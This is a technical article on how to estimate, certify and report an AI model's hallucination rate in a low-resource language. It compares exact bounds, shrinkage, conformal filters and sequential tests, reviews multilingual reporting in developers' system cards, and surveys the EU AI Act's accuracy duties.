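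Over-sampling L does add information. Dividing 2,000 labels equally among 40 languages would give L 50 instead of 20, but it would make the overall rate less precise. If English has 60% of the traffic, the other languages share the rest equally, and 10% of answers are false in every language, the margin of error on the overall rate grows from 1.3 percentage points to about 5. The developer can avoid this by keeping the random sample of 2,000 and buying another 480 labels in L, which also gives L the 500 it needs for five probabilities. The developer must still weight the answers by traffic when calculating overall figures.

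### Checking on held-out answers

Detommaso and colleagues' stopping rule compares the average error on all held-out answers before and after each correction. This protects large groups from overfitting but hardly protects L. A correction that raised the squared error in L by 0.05 would raise the overall average by only 0.0005, and a small improvement elsewhere would cancel that out.

L therefore needs its own held-out labels, which the developer has not used to make corrections. Suppose L's answers marked 90% are correct only 70% of the time. With 20 held-out answers marked 90%, the developer could reject the stated probability if 5 or more were false. This test would detect the problem 76% of the time and raise a false alarm about 4% of the time. If only a quarter of L's answers are marked 90%, finding those 20 by random sampling would take about 80 labels.

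## Choosing a method for the labels available

The methods give different guarantees, only some of which apply to L itself. The table compares the three families of methods, with the exact bound computed from a language's own labels as a baseline.

| Method | What it promises | To whom | Main assumptions | Labels needed | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact bound | The hallucination rate is below a limit | This language | Random sample, independent and correct labels | 19 without an error for a 15% limit, 59 for 5% | Many sound languages don't pass |
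| Small-area estimation | An estimate and interval for every language | Languages on average | The linking model is right | A few in each of many languages | Moves an unusual language towards the others |
| Conformal filter, own threshold | 90% of filtered answers have no false claims | This language, averaged over possible samples | Labelled and future answers are exchangeable | At least 9 | May delete most of the content |
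| Conformal filter, threshold from other languages | The same | A random new language | Languages are exchangeable | At least 9 labelled languages | One language can have far lower coverage |
| Multicalibration | Stated probabilities match observed frequencies | Every named group, weighted by size | Labels represent future answers | About 100 per stated probability in each language | Allows large errors in small groups |

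A meaningful promise to L itself always requires labels from L.

### What the operator can say about L

Suppose the operator will offer the assistant without restrictions in a given language only after showing, with 95% confidence, that at most 15% of its answers in that language are hallucinated. The exact binomial calculation gives the following rules. The last column shows how often a language with a true hallucination rate of 10% would pass.

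| Labels in L | Approve with at most | Conclude that L is above 15% with at least | Chance of approval at a true rate of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | Never | 0% |
| 20 | 0 errors | 7 errors | 12% |
| 150 | 15 errors | 31 errors | 57% |
| 500 | 61 errors | 89 errors | 95% |

The evaluator has to choose the number of labels in advance. If the evaluator tested L further because of its first 20 labels, the last two rows also hold only with fresh labels.

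**With no labels**, the Fay–Herriot model predicts a rate of 10% for L, with an interval from 2% to 18%. The operator can use this prediction for planning but can't defend any claim about L's actual rate. Translating questions into English is probably the best default for ordinary questions, because the operator at least knows how reliable the assistant is in English. Yao and colleagues tested three systems in five African languages and found that translation raised their average accuracy from 70–84% to 89–92%, although the systems only had to choose from a list of options. The operator should tell users that the answers are translations, and should send a question to a person if a false answer could cause serious harm. If nobody is available, the assistant should decline to answer it. Yao and colleagues measured how often requests went to a person, but not how long users waited or whether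 they got a good answer.

With 20 labels and 6 errors, the operator can say that L's error rate is probably between 12% and 54%. They can't approve L, and they are one error short of showing that it exceeds the limit. They can now filter L's answers with a threshold set from its own labels (0.81 in the earlier example). If the filter leaves too few answers to be useful, they can still use translation. The operator should describe the filter's 90% as an average over possible samples.

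**150 labels.** If 45 of the 150 answers are hallucinated, the exact interval for the hallucination rate is 23% to 38%, and the operator can say that L is failing. With 16 to 30 errors, the operator can't yet tell whether L is failing, and L should stay under the same restrictions. The developer can now give a stronger guarantee for the filter. If they sort the 150 threshold values and use the 142nd, they can state with 95% confidence that at least 90% of filtered answers will contain no false claims.

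With **500 labels**, most languages get a clear decision unless their rates are close to the limit. A language with a true rate of 12% still has only a 59% chance of approval. If 30% of L's answers are hallucinated, the exact interval extends about 4 percentage points either side, so the operator has little reason to keep using the shrunken estimate for L. The operator can also check five different stated probabilities if L's answers are evenly divided among them.

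### Using the methods together

The operator can use a shrunken estimate to rank languages, an exact bound to approve one, and a conformal threshold to filter answers in any language that isn't approved.

Shrunken estimates are better for ranking languages because the highest direct estimates are often high by chance. L and the earlier example language N both had a direct estimate of 30%, but N's shrunken estimate is higher (22% against 12.6%) because its 200 labels make the problem more certain. N already has enough labels for a decision, so the next labels should go to L and any other languages whose direct and shrunken estimates differ widely.

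The evaluator then draws fresh labels in the chosen language and applies the exact bound, ignoring the shrunken estimate. If the evaluator approved a language because its first 20 labels looked good and then counted those labels again, the bound would be too low.

If the language doesn't pass, the developer can use the same fresh labels to set the language's filter. Reusing labels is usually risky, but here it makes the filter more cautious, because the developer filters only when the sample contains many errors, and more errors tend to raise the threshold. To limit the error rate among the answers users see, the developer needs a certified threshold instead.

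### Spending the next 1,000 labels

Kawano and colleagues allocated labels to each group in proportion to its size. Fogliato and colleagues did the same in their main tests, but sampled at least 10 questions from every subgroup that had at least 50.

The following example divides 1,000 labels among five languages. Each cell shows the number of labels and, in brackets, the chance of a correct decision at the 15% limit. The correct decision is to approve P, Q, R and S, and to conclude that the rate for L is above 15%.

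| | P | Q | R | S | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traffic | 60% | 25% | 10% | 4% | 1% |
| True hallucination rate | 5% | 8% | 10% | 12% | 30% |
| Equal | 200 (over 99%) | 200 (92%) | 200 (65%) | 200 (30%) | 200 (over 99%) |
| By traffic | 600 (over 99%) | 250 (95%) | 100 (32%) | 40 (13%) | 10 (35%) |
| By variance | 90 (92%) | 140 (77%) | 171 (55%) | 200 (30%) | 399 (over 99%) |
| By closeness to the limit | 60 (82%) | 134 (81%) | 281 (81%) | 465 (55%) | 60 (84%) |
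| S postponed | 120 (98%) | 250 (95%) | 500 (95%) | 0 | 130 (99%) |

Of the first four rules, allocation by traffic gives the most precise overall rate, with a margin of error of 1.5 points compared with 2.1 for equal allocation. But it would probably leave L undecided.

Allocation by variance makes the number of labels proportional to rate × (1 − rate), so all five estimates have the same margin of error, about 4.5 points. This suits a published table of rates but wastes labels when the purpose is approval, because L gets 399 labels when far fewer would show that it is failing. Survey statisticians often use a variant, Neyman allocation, which also accounts for each group's size and minimizes the error of the overall rate. Here it would give 531, 275, 122, 53 and 19 labels, close to the allocation by traffic.

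Allocation by closeness to the limit gives each language roughly the number of labels it needs for an 80% chance of a correct decision. This number grows quickly near the limit:

labels needed ≈ ((1.645 × √(limit × (1 − limit)) + 0.84 × √(rate × (1 − rate))) / (limit − rate))²

The formula gives about 60 labels for P, 280 for R and 820 for S. After P and R get theirs, only 465 are left for S, which give it a 55% chance of approval. On average, allocating labels this way leads to no more correct decisions than dividing them equally.

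Postponing S is better if the operator can keep restricting answers in S for a while. Each of the other four languages then has at least a 95% chance of a correct decision, and the chance that all four decisions are correct is about 89%, compared with 60% under equal allocation. But S's speakers have to wait even though the assistant already meets the limit in their language. An operator who postponed S every year would never approve it, so S should have priority in the next budget.

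These calculations assume the evaluator roughly knows the rates beforehand. For L, the formula gives about 40 labels using the available estimate of 30%, but more than 1,000 using the other estimate, 12.6%. It makes sense to start with a small number of labels and continue only if the result is unclear, but this requires a test that allows repeated checks.

### Stopping when the results look good

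Suppose an evaluator labels answers in batches of 20, calculates the exact 95% bound after each batch, and approves the language as soon as the bound is below 15%. If the true rate is exactly 15%, a single check would wrongly approve the language at most 5% of the time. With five checks, at 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 labels, the chance of a wrong approval is about 10.5%. More checks would raise it further.

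The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% risk among the planned checks, giving 1% to each of the five. The evaluator can also use a running score that allows a check after every label. It starts at 1 and changes as follows:

after a correct answer: multiply by (1 − q) / (1 − limit)

after a hallucinated answer: multiply by q / limit

Here q is the hallucination rate the evaluator expects, which must be below the limit. With a 15% limit and a q of 5%, each correct answer multiplies the score by 1.118 and each hallucinated answer divides it by 3. The evaluator approves the language if the score reaches 20.

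If the true rate is 15%, the expected score after the next label equals the current score, because 0.85 × 1.118 + 0.15 × 1/3 = 1. If the true rate is higher, the score tends to fall. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such a score ever reaching 20 times its starting value is at most 5%. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and the risk of wrong approval is still at most 5%.

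| Errors so far | Labels needed, number fixed in advance | Labels needed, checking after every answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19 | 27 |
| 1 | 30 | 38 |
| 2 | 40 | 49 |
| 3 | 50 | 60 |
| 4 | 59 | 71 |

The flexibility requires about 8 to 12 extra labels in these cases. The evaluator can offset part of this by stopping early when a language does well. At a true rate of 5%, the score reaches 20 after about 60 labels on average.

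The evaluator can set q from the shrunken estimate. A poor choice can slow the test a lot but doesn't increase the risk of wrong approval, so other languages' labels can help here without weakening the guarantee for L. For example, if a language's true rate is 10%, the score with a q of 5% tends to fall, and the language may never pass. With a q of 10%, it would pass after about 280 labels on average. An evaluator who is unsure which q to use can run both scores, starting each at one half, and approve when their sum reaches 20.

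A second score can show that a language is failing. With a q of 30%, each hallucinated answer doubles this score and each correct one multiplies it by 0.82. If L's true rate is 30%, the score should reach 20 after about 45 labels on average. L's first 20 labels would have brought it to about 4.2. But if the evaluator chose L because those labels looked bad, the evaluator has to restart the score at 1 and use new labels.

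With either score, an evaluator who wants 95% confidence in all decisions across 40 languages has to wait for a score of 800 instead of 20, which takes 61 error-free labels at a 15% limit. The observed error rate at approval also tends to be too low, because the evaluator stopped when the results looked good, so the evaluator shouldn't report it as an ordinary estimate. Fixed-sequence testing can't replace either score, because it doesn't let the developer add labels and try again.

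### A model report for L

An operator with 20 labels in L could publish a report like this one, in which the model name and dates are invented.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version | Assistant 4.1, snapshot of 2 November 2026, with web search |
| Unit | Whole answer, hallucinated if it contains at least one false or unsupported claim |
| Sampling | Simple random sample of answers in L, 3 to 30 November 2026 |
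| Grader | Two native speakers, with a third to settle disagreements; no machine judge |
| Labels from L | 20: 14 correct, 6 hallucinated, no refusals |
| Direct estimate | 30%, with an exact 95% interval from 12% to 54% |
| Correction for choosing L among 40 languages | Interval from 6% to 68% |
| Shrunken estimate | 12.6%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 20% |
| If 5% of languages are unusual | 17%, with a 95% interval from 8% to 40% |
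| Kind of coverage | Direct intervals: L itself. Other intervals: the average over languages, if the model is right |
| Filter | Removes claims that score 0.81 or less; 90% of filtered answers have no false claims, averaged over possible samples |
| Decision | Not approved at the 15% limit; filtered answers only; medical and legal questions go to a person |

The labels describe one model version's answers, so the operator needs new labels to approve L again after an update. A linking model could still use the old results to help predict the new version's rate, but those results can't count as labels for that version.

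### What developers publish

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports factual accuracy on AA-Omniscience, a set of questions on 41 topics that the model answers without searching the web. The card lists correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions separately, which is good practice. According to the card, for example, Mythos 5.1 gave more correct and more incorrect answers than Mythos 5 because it abstained less often. But the card doesn't break these results down by language.

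The card's multilingual results are average accuracies on other benchmarks: 94.0% across 42 languages on Global MMLU and 93.0% across 11 languages on MILU, which covers English and ten Indian languages. An average of 94% could mean 95% in 41 languages and 53% in the other one. The card also states that "output quality varies by language", but a speaker of Yoruba or Igbo, two of the languages tested, can't tell from the averages how well the model does in their language. Anthropic's earlier card for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more informative because it compared English with several low-resource languages.

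OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures hallucinations in ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged for factual errors. It reports how often the new model makes any error and how often it repeats the flagged one. OpenAI warns that these conversations are especially prone to hallucination, so the results don't estimate the rate in ordinary use. They are a reasonable way to compare two models on difficult cases. But a language whose speakers rarely flag errors would hardly affect the results, and the card's section on hallucinations has no figures for individual languages. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* lists multilingual performance among the areas it evaluates.

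The Anthropic and OpenAI cards therefore don't give the number of labels from L, a direct estimate or its interval, which are the most important lines of the report above for someone deciding whether to use one of these assistants in L.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act's main accuracy requirements apply to high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a public benefit. A general chatbot isn't high-risk just because it answers questions in L, but a tool that uses the same model to assess benefit claims could be.

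Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy" and providers to state the level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also describe, when appropriate, how the system performs for the specific groups of people it is intended for. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include the expected overall accuracy and the degree of accuracy for those groups. Article 10 requires training and test data to be sufficiently representative of them. Most of these duties were originally set to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a postponement in November 2025, so providers need to check which dates now apply.

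Providers of general-purpose models have separate duties. Anthropic covers its obligations under the Act's code of practice for these models in a compliance framework about systemic risks. These risks concern large-scale harms more than error rates in one language.

These articles don't mention speakers of a particular language, but L's speakers would seem to count as a group if the provider intends the system for them. The provider would then have to state an accuracy figure for L, which is more than the two system cards do for hallucinations. But the articles set no maximum error rate, minimum number of labels or required level of confidence, and they don't distinguish between coverage for one group and coverage on average. They also don't explicitly require a provider that reports L's hallucination rate as 12.6% to include the direct estimate of 30%.
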